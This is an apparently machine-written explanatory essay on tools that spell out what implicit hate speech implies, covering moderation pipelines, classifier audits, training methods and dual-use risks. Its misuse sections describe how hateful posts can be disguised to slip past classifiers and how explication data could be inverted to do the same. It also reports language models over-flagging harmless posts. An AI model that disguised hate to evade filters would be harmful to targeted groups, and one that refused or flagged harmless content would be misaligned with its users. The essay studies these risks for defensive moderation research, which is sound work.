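# Tools That Make Implicit Hate Speech Explicit: Misuse Risk and Whether Restricting Them to Moderators Helps

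## Implicit hate speech, content moderation and dual use

Hate speech is language that attacks or demeans people for belonging to a group, such as a religion, an ethnic minority or a sexual minority. Some of it is explicit, but in implicit hate speech the writer hints, jokes or uses a code, and readers infer the insult. An explication tool is software that takes an implicit post and writes its implied statement, a sentence that spells out what the post says about its target. A content moderator, who decides whether posts break a platform's rules, can then judge a plain sentence instead of a hint. But the same software might also help someone produce hate speech, so researchers often propose that only trained moderators or vetted researchers should have the tool or see its output.

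### Explicit and implicit hate speech

Explicit hate speech attacks a group in openly hostile words. Implicit hate speech uses insinuation, stereotype, irony or code instead of slurs or open insults, so the reader has to infer the hostility. For example, if the islanders are an invented group, "Islanders are thieves" is explicit, while "Lock up your bikes, the islanders are back for the summer" implies roughly the same claim without stating it.

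The indirect version has practical advantages for its author. ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Hatred*, point out that it leaves extremist groups with plausible deniability (the remark was only about bikes) and that filters which search for keywords find nothing to catch. The main forms are these:

- Stereotype: the post ties a group to a bad trait and lets the reader draw the conclusion, as with the bikes.
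- Irony: the writer attacks through sarcasm or a joke, as in a tweet that feigns horror at Disney having to hire Americans.
- Coded terms: a dog whistle is a word or phrase with an innocent public meaning and a second, hostile meaning that an in-group knows.
- Insinuating questions: "Has anyone asked how the islanders paid for those boats?" accuses without asserting anything.

Researchers classify implicit hate speech in different ways. ElSherief and colleagues use six classes: grievance on behalf of the majority, incitement, claims of inferiority, irony, stereotypes and misinformation, and threats. *Cracking the Code* (2025) sorts posts by technique (irony, metaphor, pun, argot, abbreviation, idiom) and leaves out rhetorical questions because they are less frequent. The mix of types depends heavily on the source of the posts. Among 4,153 implicitly hateful tweets that ElSherief and colleagues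 gathered around American hate groups, 35% expressed grievance and only 3% were ironic. In an earlier collection, the Social Bias Inference Corpus, they found that 31% of posts are the opening question of a mean joke.

Human readers also disagree about such material. In the *Latent Hatred* project, three crowd workers labeled each tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or neither, and all three agreed on only 45.6% of the tweets.

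### What automated filters miss

On 21 September 2022, people posted about 375 million public tweets. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood et al., 2026) estimates from labelled samples of that day's tweets that 0.29% were hateful on average across eight languages, which meant roughly 225,000 hateful original tweets. No staff could read every post to find them, so platforms use classifiers, models that label a text as, for example, hateful or not hateful, usually with a score.

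Many classifiers react to vocabulary more than to meaning. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on commercial classifiers. It tested five services that any website could plug in, using about five million queries. The team took texts from four public datasets and balanced them between hateful and harmless items. Civil Comments (long comments) and HateXplain (short posts) contain mainly explicit hate. The Social Bias Inference Corpus and the partly machine-written ToxiGen lean towards implicit hate. The team ran the comparison in March and April 2024 and repeated it that summer with consistent results.

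Each cell below gives the percentage of hateful texts that the service missed, followed by the percentage of harmless texts that it wrongly flagged.

| Service | ToxiGen (implicit) | Social Bias Inference Corpus (implicit) | Civil Comments (explicit) | HateXplain (explicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 51.9 / 7.2 | 25.1 / 12.9 | 8.1 / 7.5 | 20.0 / 44.2 |
| Google text moderation | 35.5 / 39.1 | 22.4 / 50.3 | 1.8 / 58.4 | 4.0 / 76.8 |
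| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 63.9 / 16.4 | 42.0 / 32.0 | 28.1 / 20.4 | 10.3 / 61.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 33.2 / 5.6 | 53.4 / 9.0 | 25.6 / 17.1 | 8.9 / 41.1 |
| Perspective API | 75.4 / 1.2 | 55.0 / 21.8 | 20.9 / 3.3 | 20.6 / 42.3 |

Every service missed a larger share of the hate in both implicit datasets than in either explicit one. Google's miss rates were low because it flagged so much text, whether hateful or harmless. Of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it flagged 385. OpenAI's reported miss rate of 33.2% on ToxiGen is probably a misprint. The audit also gives OpenAI an accuracy of 70.3% on that dataset, and with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts and 5.6% false alarms, that accuracy implies a miss rate near 54%. The other four services' ToxiGen figures are consistent.

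To find out why the services failed, Hartmann and colleagues swapped identity words in otherwise identical sentences and estimated how much each word raised or lowered the hate score. Replacing a majority-group term with "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered scores and helped hateful sentences get through. The services therefore tend to flag neutral sentences that mention a minority and miss contempt expressed in cheerful language.

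These figures cover only English and describe the services in 2024. One of the five, Perspective, will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to the *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* from Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it.

A live platform showed the same weakness. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, set up private channels on the streaming site Twitch and tested its automatic chat filter, AutoMod, at the strictest setting. AutoMod flagged 22% of the hateful messages they posted overall and 6.8% of those from two implicit-hate datasets. When the team added slurs to messages that had slipped through, AutoMod caught all of them. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or encourage.

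Spelling out what a post implies gives a classifier or a tired moderator a sentence to check against a rule. The bike remark contains no slur or accusation, but the statement it implies, "Islanders steal", accuses a group of a crime. That statement doesn't settle whether the post breaks the rules, because platform rules often depend on what the author meant. Instagram, for example, may allow hateful words from a user who shares them to challenge them. Someone who quotes the bike remark to condemn it types the same words as someone who means it, and *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*, a peer-reviewed survey of platform policies and detection models, concludes that current systems cannot reliably infer intent from short text.

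### From flag to appeal

A post becomes suspect when a classifier gives it a high score or a user reports it. Hartmann and colleagues describe some sites that send suspect posts to a person, with the score as guidance, and others that send only posts with scores near the cut-off. A blog without staff may rely on the cut-off alone, although Jigsaw advises against full automation. Human review, which engineers also call human-in-the-loop, means that a person checks the system's output before any action is taken.

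Scores can also help moderators decide which tweets to review first. Tonneau and colleagues found that no classifier they tried, including OpenAI's general-purpose language model GPT-5.1 when given no examples, could separate hateful tweets from the rest without flagging many harmless ones or missing much of the hate. Yet the best specialised models ranked tweets well, placing about half of the hateful ones in the top 3.2% of scores. The main limit is then how many tweets moderators can read. In a simulation with as many moderators as Twitter had reported, reviewing the top-ranked tweets prevented only 24.5% of users' engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages.

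The moderator compares the post with the platform's written rules and picks a response. The platform can delete the post, add a warning, restrict it by age or country, stop recommending it, or suspend the account. Often the platform takes no action. Five months after the 2022 snapshot, Tonneau and colleagues found 80% of the hateful tweets still online.

Users who disagree with a decision can appeal to the platform. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, promises on its *Digital Services Act* page that a human will review every report and appeal. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, users can also turn to an independent dispute body, whether they want their own post restored or somebody else's taken down. Appeals do change outcomes. Creatives Unite's *DSA* (2026) reports that platforms reversed nearly 50 million decisions in two years under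 the law, across all kinds of content and accounts.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the last stage of moderation, disputes over platforms' decisions. Between April 2025 and March 2026 the Centre reviewed 1,433 posts that platforms had left up after someone reported them as hate speech, and it disagreed with the platform in 70% of cases. That figure is weak evidence about moderation in general, because people bring the cases they think the platform got wrong. It also combines explicit and implicit hate. The Centre took 65 days on average to decide a dispute of any type, and its decisions are not binding. Three civil society groups obtained more than 1,000 decisions, and the Centre knows of only a handful that platforms carried out.

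### Who the moderators are

"Moderator" covers several kinds of worker. Some are employed by the platform. Many work for outsourcing firms, often outside richer countries, and Hartmann and colleagues cite pay as low as $1.80 an hour for work that exposes people to distressing material and damages their mental health. Others are volunteers. On Twitch, streamers appoint their own channel's moderators, who can adjust AutoMod's filters and see the messages it holds back. A rule that only moderators may use a tool could therefore limit it to a few hundred salaried specialists or open it to anyone a streamer appoints.

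The number of paid moderators is also shrinking. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said in June 2026 that AI already did half of its content review (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). The *Financial Times* learned that the company wants AI to do more than 90% of the work for some formats by the end of the year (The News International, 2026, *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI*). TikTok is making similar cuts (Elton, November 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*).

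Meta employees told the *Guardian* that some of the remaining teams have half their former staff and that the AI systems miss nuance, particularly outside English. In a reply quoted in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Meta said its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing the rules and find 10% more violations. Both could be true, since Meta's figures are averages over all violations, including spam and nudity, and the systems could still miss veiled hate in Slovak or Arabic.

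### Dual use

In trade law, "dual use" refers to goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications. Few language technology projects fit that description, so *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora et al., 2023) proposes a definition for the field. It defines dual use as the malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts (code, data, models) that their makers developed without harmful intent. The reuser must intend to harm people, and the paper emphasises harm to marginalised groups.

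They exclude unintended side effects, such as translation software that reproduces gender stereotypes. They also exclude systems whose main purpose is harmful from the start, and give the example of software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. By this standard, running an explication tool to collect hateful sentences for posting is dual use, but a moderator deleting a harmless joke because the tool misread it is not, however unfair the deletion.

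Kaffee and colleagues based the definition partly on an anonymous online survey of people who work in language technology, open from April to June 2022. Of 256 participants, 48 completed it, most of them academics and nearly all in Europe or North America. In the survey, 77% said dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. When asked how they prevent misuse of their work, 31.8% said they take no steps, the most common answer, and 22.7% said they choose tasks they believe are hard to abuse. Only 37.5% felt positive about their institution's support. Some respondents limit access to what they build, but Kaffee and colleagues warn that this can also shut out legitimate users.

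The survey had only 48 respondents, so its percentages are imprecise. People who finish a questionnaire about misuse probably care about it more than their colleagues do, so the share of the field that takes no precautions may well have been higher than the survey found. The survey also predates ChatGPT, which made fluent text generation widely available a few months later.

Explication tools don't fit easily into this way of thinking because they are designed to produce blunt hateful sentences, so nobody has to break or retrain them to get one. How much do these tools help people who want to spread hate, given what those people can already write or download? And does restricting the tools to moderators reduce that harm?

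## How a tool writes out what a hateful post implies

An explication tool rewrites a post in four steps. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ImpScore*, use a mild example to show a language model what they want from it: "it is not a good idea to be trustful of foreigners" should become "foreigners are not trustful". For this sentence, the steps are:

1. The post goes in as text, usually without the thread around it or any information about the author. This one looks like advice and insults nobody.
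2. The tool identifies the target group. Here the post names foreigners, but many posts only hint at the group through a nickname, a place or a news event.
3. The tool infers the unstated claim. People who advise against trusting someone usually have a reason, and the most obvious reason is that the person can't be trusted.
4. The tool writes the claim as a short sentence with the group as its subject. The polite framing ("it is not a good idea to") disappears.

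Even this example contains a small error. "Trustful" means inclined to trust others, and Wang and colleagues presumably meant "trustworthy". Step 3 is also a guess, since the text alone doesn't show whether the post's author means it.

Most tools use a single language model to write the group and the claim together, instead of having a separate component for each step. A language model is a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next word.

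### Training a model on annotated posts

The approach goes back to *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019), for which crowd workers answered questions about 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites. The questions covered whether the post was offensive, whether its author meant to offend, whether it was sexual, whether it targeted a group and which one, what it implied about that group, and whether the author seemed to belong to it. Workers who found nothing offensive in a post skipped the questions about groups. Three workers answered for each post, and they wrote the implied statements in a fixed pattern, such as "women are" followed by an adjective. For the post "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", the implied statement is "women are less qualified". A full set of answers is called a "frame", and the frames make up the Social Bias Inference Corpus.

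Sap and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by continuing its training on posts followed by the workers' answers. On new posts, it named the target group fairly well but had more trouble with the implied statement. They scored both outputs with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many words and short phrases a machine's text shares with a human's. The best scores were 77.9 for the group and 52.6 for the statement.

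ElSherief and colleagues applied the same idea to implicit hate speech and kept only two of the answers, the target and the implied statement. They first added examples of the rarer types to their hate-group tweets, which brought the total to 6,346, and two annotators wrote both answers for each tweet. For training, they joined everything into one sequence:

$$\text{start},\ p_1,\dots,p_n,\ \text{separator},\ g_1,\dots,g_k,\ \text{separator},\ s_1,\dots,s_m,\ \text{end}$$

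Here the $p$ are the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the post, the $g$ those of the target group and the $s$ those of the implied statement. If $x_l$ is the token at position $l$, training minimises

$$-\sum_l \log P(x_l \mid x_{<l})$$

Training adjusts the model to make each token in the annotated sequences as probable as possible given all the tokens before it. In use, the model receives only the post and generates the rest from left to right. It has already generated the group when it starts on the claim, so a wrong group usually leads to a wrong claim.

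The model gives probabilities for the next token, and a decoding method uses them to choose the text. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations (here three) and returns the one with the highest overall probability. Top-p sampling draws at random from the most likely tokens, here those that together hold 92% of the probability. The choice of method made a large difference for GPT-2. The first number in each cell below is the average score against the two annotators' answers, and the second is the score against the closer answer. ROUGE-L is another measure of overlap, based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share.

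| Decoding | Target group, BLEU | Implied statement, BLEU | Implied statement, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.3 / 67.6 | 42.3 / 59.3 | 32.7 / 47.4 |
| Top-p sampling | 58.0 / 76.9 | 55.1 / 69.3 | 39.6 / 53.1 |
| Beam search | 61.3 / 83.9 | 58.9 / 75.3 | 48.3 / 65.9 |

These scores are a rough guide at best. "Islanders are thieves" and "Islanders are lazy" share two of their three words but make different accusations, while a good paraphrase scores badly if it uses other words. *Chain of Explanation* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2023) compared single-word BLEU with people's ratings of how informative an explanation was and found a correlation of only 0.31.

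GPT-2 can get the target of a post wrong, which matters more than a poor choice of words. One tweet in the dataset warns that "soon white people will not be a majority anywhere". The annotator gave minorities as the target and wrote that they want to take over the world. GPT-2 gave white people as the target and wrote that they have been driven out of the country. ElSherief and colleagues count this as broadly correct because it is the complement of the right answer, but a moderator who relied on it would misidentify whom the tweet attacks.

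### Prompting larger models

Huang and colleagues call their technique a prompting method, though they fine-tuned small models, including GPT-2 and BART, on the *Latent Hatred* tweets. They inserted two pieces of information between the tweet and the explanation, namely that the tweet is hateful and which group it targets. BART's single-word BLEU score rose from 43.2 to 61.8.

Nearly all of that gain came from naming the group. When Huang and colleagues removed the group, the score fell to 45.5. Removing the statement that the tweet is hateful made no difference (61.9). Human annotators supplied the group names, which a tool on a live platform wouldn't have, so 45.5 is the more realistic figure. Human raters rated the method more favorably. On a seven-point scale, they gave BART's explanations 4.48 for informativeness and the annotators' own 5.20, although the comparison covers only 68 samples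 and BART again had the correct group.

Larger models can write out what a post implies without any fine-tuning. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Covert Toxicity Detection by Retrieving and Generating References*, asked GPT-3.5 what a post implied, then gave it the post with its own interpretation and asked whether the post was hateful. On *Latent Hatred*, this raised the F1 score, which combines the share of hateful posts found with the share of flags that are right, from 0.593 to 0.615. Asking the model to reason step by step lowered it to 0.572. The interpretations also improved the scores of conventional classifiers, with BERT rising from 0.683 to 0.709 and the larger RoBERTa from 0.733 to 0.742. The gains were small, and RoBERTa without interpretations still beat GPT-3.5 with them by a wide margin.

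Wang and colleagues wanted explicit sentences for a different purpose, to train a program that measures how implicit a sentence is. The training required pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one implicit and one explicit. The two annotated datasets supplied 20,352 pairs written by people. Given a short instruction and the example about foreigners, GPT-3.5 wrote explicit versions of another 31,256 implicit posts from three hate speech datasets.

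The program, ImpScore, converts a sentence into numbers and extracts two lists from them, $h_s$ for the literal meaning and $h_p$ for the intended one. A matrix $W$ translates the intended meaning into the same space as the literal one, and the score is the distance between them:

$$I = 1 - \cos(h_s,\ h_p W)$$

The implicitness score runs from 0, for a sentence that says what it means, to 2. On sentence pairs not used in training, the implicit sentences averaged 1.30 and the explicit ones 0.51. Wang and colleagues also sorted hateful sentences by score and gave them to GPT-4-Turbo, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's moderation service. On two of three datasets, all three systems recognised fewer of the sentences as the score rose. An explication tool moves a post towards the low end of this scale, where classifiers do better.

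### Looking up what the post refers to

A model cannot work out an insinuation about a person or event it has no information about. To supply that information, a retrieval system searches a collection of documents for passages related to the post and adds them to the model's prompt.

Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues (2026) give an example from Italy in *RAGing Against Misogyny*. In November 2023 a man murdered his former girlfriend, the student Giulia Cecchettin, and her sister Elena publicly blamed patriarchal culture. When a post suggested Elena as woman of the year, a commenter answered that silence is dignified and that the show must go on. Without retrieval, Llama 3.1 explained the comment as "Women are exploited to attract audiences and attention". With the Wikipedia article on the murder in its prompt, it wrote "Women who speak publicly about their suffering are not dignified", which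 is much closer to what the comment implied.

To find that article, the system fetches the Wikipedia pages that match the names in the comment and the headline above it. It keeps up to eight sentences from each page, prioritizing those that mention the names, and discards whatever has too little in common with the comment. Crescenzi and colleagues also tried two other sources, the slang entries in Wiktionary and two academic books on misogyny.

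Two of the authors rated explanations for 100 posts in each language without knowing which system had written them. They gave a 2 if the explanation identified the implied assumption and had clear support, a 1 if it was partly right, and a 0 if it was unsupported or wrong. In Italian, the average score was 0.59 without retrieval and 0.93 with passages retrieved from the books. In English, it barely changed (1.35 and 1.36), probably because the English posts were often crude jokes that needed no background knowledge.

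The raters also chose the explanation they liked best. In Italian, they preferred a retrieval-based explanation in 88 cases and the plain one in 18. That comparison favours retrieval because each post had up to three retrieval-based explanations but only one plain one. The raters chose 41% of the explanations based on the books and 22% of the plain ones. In 61 of the 200 Italian judgments, they rejected every explanation.

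With retrieval from the books, the share of posts that Llama recognised as misogynistic rose from 89% to 92% in Italian but fell from 97% to 72% in English.

*PEACE 2.0* (Damo, Petiot and colleagues, 2026) draws on human rights documents instead of background about the post. Its collection holds 32,792 texts from the United Nations, European Union law and the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. A classifier first labels the post as hateful or not. The system then finds the three paragraphs most similar to the post and has a language model summarise them. The same model writes an explanation from the post, the label, the classifier's confidence and the summary.

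Damo and colleagues had three raters score explanations of implicit hate from 1 to 5. With retrieval, the average score for informativeness rose from 2.72 to 4.64, persuasiveness from 3.86 to 4.72, and soundness (logical coherence) only from 4.58 to 4.80. Each average is based on 25 explanations. The study defines informativeness as relevant contextual or factual content, so adding a summary of official documents raises that score almost by definition. The raters weren't asked whether an explanation had found the right implied claim. A UN report on why it is harmful to call foreigners untrustworthy isn't evidence that a particular post did so.

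Retrieval may be most useful when the hostility depends on a false story. *HateMirage* (2026) covers such comments. In its tests, models write out the target, the intent and the implication separately, with and without retrieved facts.

### Three forms of output

These systems return different kinds of text. For the post about foreigners, the possible outputs are:

- A label with a reason: "Hateful. The post encourages distrust of people because of where they come from."
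- A reported claim: "The post implies that foreigners are not trustworthy."
- A bare restatement: "Foreigners are not trustworthy."

PEACE 2.0 gives a label and a reason for it. For Lee and colleagues, GPT-3.5 wrote explanations that attribute the implied claim to the post, as in their example beginning "The post suggests that". The annotators of *Social Bias Frames* and *Latent Hatred* stated the implied claim directly, without attributing it to the post, so models trained on their work do the same. GPT-3.5 also wrote such direct statements for ImpScore, as did Llama for Crescenzi and colleagues.

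A bare restatement is itself explicit hate speech. Nothing in it marks it as analysis of somebody else's words, so anyone who copies it from a moderator's screen into a comment box has posted hate speech. A reported claim contains the same words but attributes them to the post, and deleting "The post implies that" turns it into a bare restatement. A label with a reason describes what the post does and asserts nothing about foreigners, so a reader who wanted a hateful sentence would have to write it. The boundary between a reported claim and a label with a reason isn't sharp, because a reason that repeats the whole stereotype is a reported claim with a label in front.

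Lee and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 only the annotators' bare restatements, without the tweets, and it judged 98% of them hateful. A bare restatement therefore reads as hate even without the post it came from. When GPT-3.5 saw only its own interpretations, it judged 78% hateful. The "post suggests" wording may account for some of the gap, but Lee and colleagues attribute it to the annotators knowing that the tweets were hateful when the model did not.

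Huang and colleagues recognised that their explanations could contain hateful expressions and distress users, and they suggested filtering out or rewriting those expressions. If a tool writes bare restatements of what posts imply, an effective filter would delete most of its output. Having the tool attribute each claim to the post, as in "The post implies that...", looks more practical, and a moderator can learn the same thing from that wording.

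### Wrong and invented implications

Early models often produced stock phrases instead of stating what a post implied. When Sap and colleagues checked GPT-2's output by hand, they found generic stereotypes about the group. The model was mostly right when the post already used the words of the stereotype, and moderators need the least help with those posts. For a complaint about films with all-female casts, it identified no target.

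Newer systems can still match a word in a post but miss what the post means. One Italian comment in Crescenzi and colleagues' data plays down women's fear of male violence by claiming that men get beaten up for a single wrong word. Because one word matched, the slang dictionary supplied the definition of an unrelated expression for baring one's breasts.

The reason a tool gives can also contradict its label, though such mistakes are at least easy to spot. *SMARTER* (2025) reproduces a Llama model's output stating that a post demeans gay people, that this falls under the definition of hate speech, and that the post is therefore "Normal".

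Errors are harder to notice when a tool attributes hostility to an innocent post, because the result reads like any other implied statement. In Wang and colleagues' training data, for example, GPT-3.5 turned a complaint that the British cheated Native Americans at cards into the claim that Native Americans are incapable of playing cards fairly. The instruction described the input as hate speech, so GPT-3.5 had to give it a hateful meaning. A linguist who checked 20 pairs, ten of them deliberately mismatched, gave that part of the data the top mark for quality.

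A neutral instruction doesn't prevent the problem. Brook and Markov (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write background notes on tweets from *Latent Hatred* without telling it that the task concerned hate speech. Like implied statements, these notes spell out hidden meanings. They raised a classifier's average F1 score from 0.72 to 0.75, but the classifier also newly flagged 187 harmless tweets, 4.4% of the test set and about 7% of its harmless tweets. One was a warning that "this is what becoming a groyper does to your life". The classifier treated it as hate once the note had explained that groypers are a far-right movement in the United States.

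The notes also made the classifier miss 158 hateful tweets that it had caught without them, often short and openly hateful ones that a long factual note diluted. The classifier did best when it received the tweet and the note as separate inputs. When Brook and Markov had Gemini merge the two into one rewritten tweet, the score fell to 0.71, lower than with no note. That is a good reason to always show the post alongside its implied statement.

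Most tests of explication tools leave out innocent posts, so it is hard to say how often the tools add hostility that isn't there. ElSherief, Huang, Damo, Crescenzi and their colleagues evaluated only explanations of hateful posts. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024), which reports that large language models are oversensitive when detecting implicit hate, criticizes an earlier study of ChatGPT's explanations for the same omission. Training data can also leave out innocent posts. GPT-2 was trained on *Latent Hatred* only to continue hateful tweets, so in none of those examples was the right answer that the tweet implies nothing.

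*Social Bias Frames* is an exception, since its data include harmless posts. When its GPT-2 model classified a post as targeting a group, the annotators agreed in 70.5% of cases. In the rest, the model could then write a stereotype about a group that the annotators did not think the post had attacked. Some of those posts insulted individuals, so not all were harmless, and current models are far more capable than GPT-2. None of these studies reports a comparable figure for a current explication tool.

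Asking the model to explain its decision may not expose the mistake either. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) asked language models why they had flagged harmless comments as toxic. The models gave stock answers about safety that seldom mentioned the people or things in the comments.

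## How these tools could be used to produce hate

An explication tool that writes bare restatements produces explicit hate speech whenever it works as intended. The dual-use argument against open access to such a tool has four premises:

1. People can use an explication tool, its training data or its answers to produce hate speech.
2. Some people would do so.
3. The hate speech they produced would get past moderation and reach readers.
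4. They could not produce it as easily without the tool.

Therefore, open access to explication tools would increase the amount of hate speech that reaches readers.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true. If filters stop the text, or if anyone could write it in a minute anyway, open access makes little difference. Even if the conclusion is true, restricting the tool might not work, or might do more harm than it prevents.

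The second premise is easy to accept in a general form. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that users posted roughly 225,000 hateful original tweets in a single day, which leaves little doubt that many people want to post hate. It is less clear whether they would bother to use an explication tool. That probably depends on whether it gives them the kind of text they want.

The fourth premise is about how the tool compares with its substitutes. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, reject this premise for their own model, HIPPO, which classifies, detoxifies and replies to hateful text. They accept that someone could use HIPPO for censorship or to generate more hate, but point out that simpler ways to produce toxic text already exist.

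The first and third premises depend on how the misuse works, and there are three routes:

- Forward use: someone enters a mild or ambiguous text and gets openly hateful text back.
- Inversion: someone uses pairs of implicit and explicit sentences to teach a model to disguise overt hate.
- Feedback: someone enters different wordings and learns from the answers which ones the tool recognises as hostile.

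### Forward use

Forward use means running the tool as a moderator would, so it takes no technical skill. The user enters a post and copies the implied statement that the tool produces. The post doesn't have to be hateful, because these tools sometimes find hostility that isn't there. General-purpose models carry a similar risk. *When Humans Leave Context Unsaid* (Chen, Zi and colleagues, 2026) found that asking these models to spell out implied views can elicit stereotypes.

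So the first premise holds for forward use, but the user gains very little, because someone who wants to call foreigners untrustworthy can already write that sentence. Tools trained on *Social Bias Frames* also tend to follow its fixed pattern of a group followed by a bad trait, so the insults they produce are short and repetitive.

The third premise is weaker still, because filters catch overt sentences best. Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) compared overt and veiled versions of the same hostility in *SoftHateBench*. They took 4,745 hateful posts about 28 groups from public datasets and used a language model to produce three "soft" versions of each. These support the same hostile conclusion in reasonable-sounding language, each more veiled than the last. Twelve systems judged every post, and the table gives the average percentage they recognised as hateful.

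| Systems tested | Original post | Soft version 1 | Soft version 2 | Soft version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older hate speech classifiers (3) | 57.3 | 16.8 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| Larger language models (2) | 87.3 | 53.1 | 33.9 | 37.2 |
| Smaller language models (4) | 91.1 | 65.0 | 45.0 | 26.5 |
| Specialised safety models (3) | 70.4 | 35.1 | 37.7 | 17.8 |
| All twelve | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |

The true difference is probably smaller than the table shows. Su and colleagues kept an original post only if at least eight of eleven detectors had flagged it, and several of those detectors were also among the twelve systems they tested. But the soft versions had to pass a safety filter to get into the benchmark. The twelve systems also date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better. Even so, the drop is large and appears in all four types of system.

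A further experiment reversed most of that drop. Su and colleagues gave three of the smaller language models the soft post together with its unstated premise, such as "this group harms our community". One of them, Qwen3-4B, then recognised 92.4% of the most veiled posts, up from 23.0%. The added premise is close to what an explication tool would write for a moderator. But the result is weaker evidence that explication helps moderators than it appears, because the test included no harmless posts and the model may simply have reacted to the hostile sentence beside the post. That reaction matters for forward use because it means even a small model recognises the claim once somebody writes it out in plain words.

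A post that is easy to catch may still stay up. Tonneau and colleagues found 80% of hateful tweets still online after five months. Some sites have no filters. But where nobody removes overt hate, people can write and post it themselves without a tool.

### Inversion

Explication tools are trained on pairs of implicit posts and the stereotypes they express. *Tox-BART* (2024), which presents one such tool, describes the Social Bias Inference Corpus and *Latent Hatred* as parallel corpora of this kind. The same pairs could be used in reverse to train a model that turns a stereotype into an implicit post, which would be a tool for disguising hate. Huang and colleagues raised a similar concern, warning that language models trained on such explanations would also learn the hateful reasoning in them.

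Turning an explicit statement into an implicit post is harder than the reverse. "Islanders steal" leaves out the bikes, the summer visitors and the friendly tone of the original remark, so a model would have to invent these details. Thousands of posts could imply the same accusation, and many of them would be clumsy or make no sense. The two datasets contain about 20,000 pairs written by people, which is enough to fine-tune a small model. How well that model would write is unknown, because the closest experiments used general-purpose language models and no explication data.

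One of these is *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (Zhao, Patwa and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in October 2025. It tested whether detectors trained only on explicit hate would still recognise the same hate in an implicit form. GPT-4 rewrote 1,000 explicitly hateful tweets as implicit ones, and people then checked whether each rewrite kept the original meaning. Only 375 rewrites passed.

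The researchers ran five detectors on those 375 and reported macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for hateful and harmless text. Their own detector, CADET, scored 0.76, and the other four scored between 0.55 and 0.68. These scores don't show what share of the rewrites each detector missed. In another test in the same study, the detectors had again learned only from explicit hate, but they judged human-written tweets from *Latent Hatred*. The five detectors averaged 0.65 on those tweets and 0.64 on GPT-4's rewrites. The comparison is rough because the test sets differ, but it suggests that machine-disguised hate is about as hard to detect as hate disguised by people.

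A rejection rate of 62.5% is probably not a serious obstacle to misuse. Zhao and colleagues needed rewrites that closely matched the original meaning, whereas someone who posts hate can accept a rewrite that makes a slightly different accusation. GPT-4 is also several generations old. More importantly for the dual-use argument, it produced the 375 successful rewrites without an explication tool or the pairs used to train one.

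Su and colleagues also mixed 155 of their machine-written posts with 155 real posts from X and asked annotators to tell them apart. The annotators were right 57.1% of the time, little better than guessing.

But disguising a post can make it harder for readers to understand. Three annotators examined 500 examples of each soft version. The table gives the percentage in which at least two annotators found a hostile standpoint and the percentage in which at least two could tell which group the post was about.

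| | Soft version 1 | Soft version 2 | Soft version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile standpoint found | 85.0 | 76.0 | 64.0 |
| Target group recognised | 99.8 | 75.6 | 68.0 |

On the most veiled version, a detector that agreed perfectly with the annotators would flag only about 64% of posts. The actual average was far lower, at 21.2%. Between the first and third versions, automatic detection fell by about half and human recognition by only a quarter. Disguise therefore still helps someone get past a filter, though part of the audience no longer understands the message. Readers who know the codes would presumably miss less of it than these annotators did.

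Machines could write implicit hate in bulk well before these studies. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to generate *TOXIGEN*, a set of 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. Half were meant to be toxic and half harmless, and 98.2% contain no slurs or profanity. The researchers wanted training data to correct classifiers that mistake any mention of a minority for hate. Annotators reviewed a sample of 792 statements and, by majority vote, judged 90.5% to be human-written.

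The total overstates how much hate GPT-3 produced. The dataset labels a statement toxic if the examples given to GPT-3 were toxic, but the model didn't always follow them. The annotators rated 30.2% of the sample as harmful, which would still mean tens of thousands of statements if the sample is typical. As the dataset's creators intended, training on it improved two classifiers' performance on three collections of human-written posts, including *Latent Hatred*.

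Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledged that bad actors could use their methods to spread machine-generated hate speech, but they published the code and data anyway, arguing that "ignoring this possibility does not make it go away". *ToxiGAN* (2026), which presents a newer generator of toxic training text, promises to release the code and models only under a research licence.

### Warnings in detoxification papers

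The clearest warnings about inversion come from research on detoxification, which rewrites toxic text as non-toxic text. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *AEGIS* that "a bad actor could invert its behavior to amplify or hallucinate harmful content". They want the system deployed only behind an interface where a human moderator checks the output.

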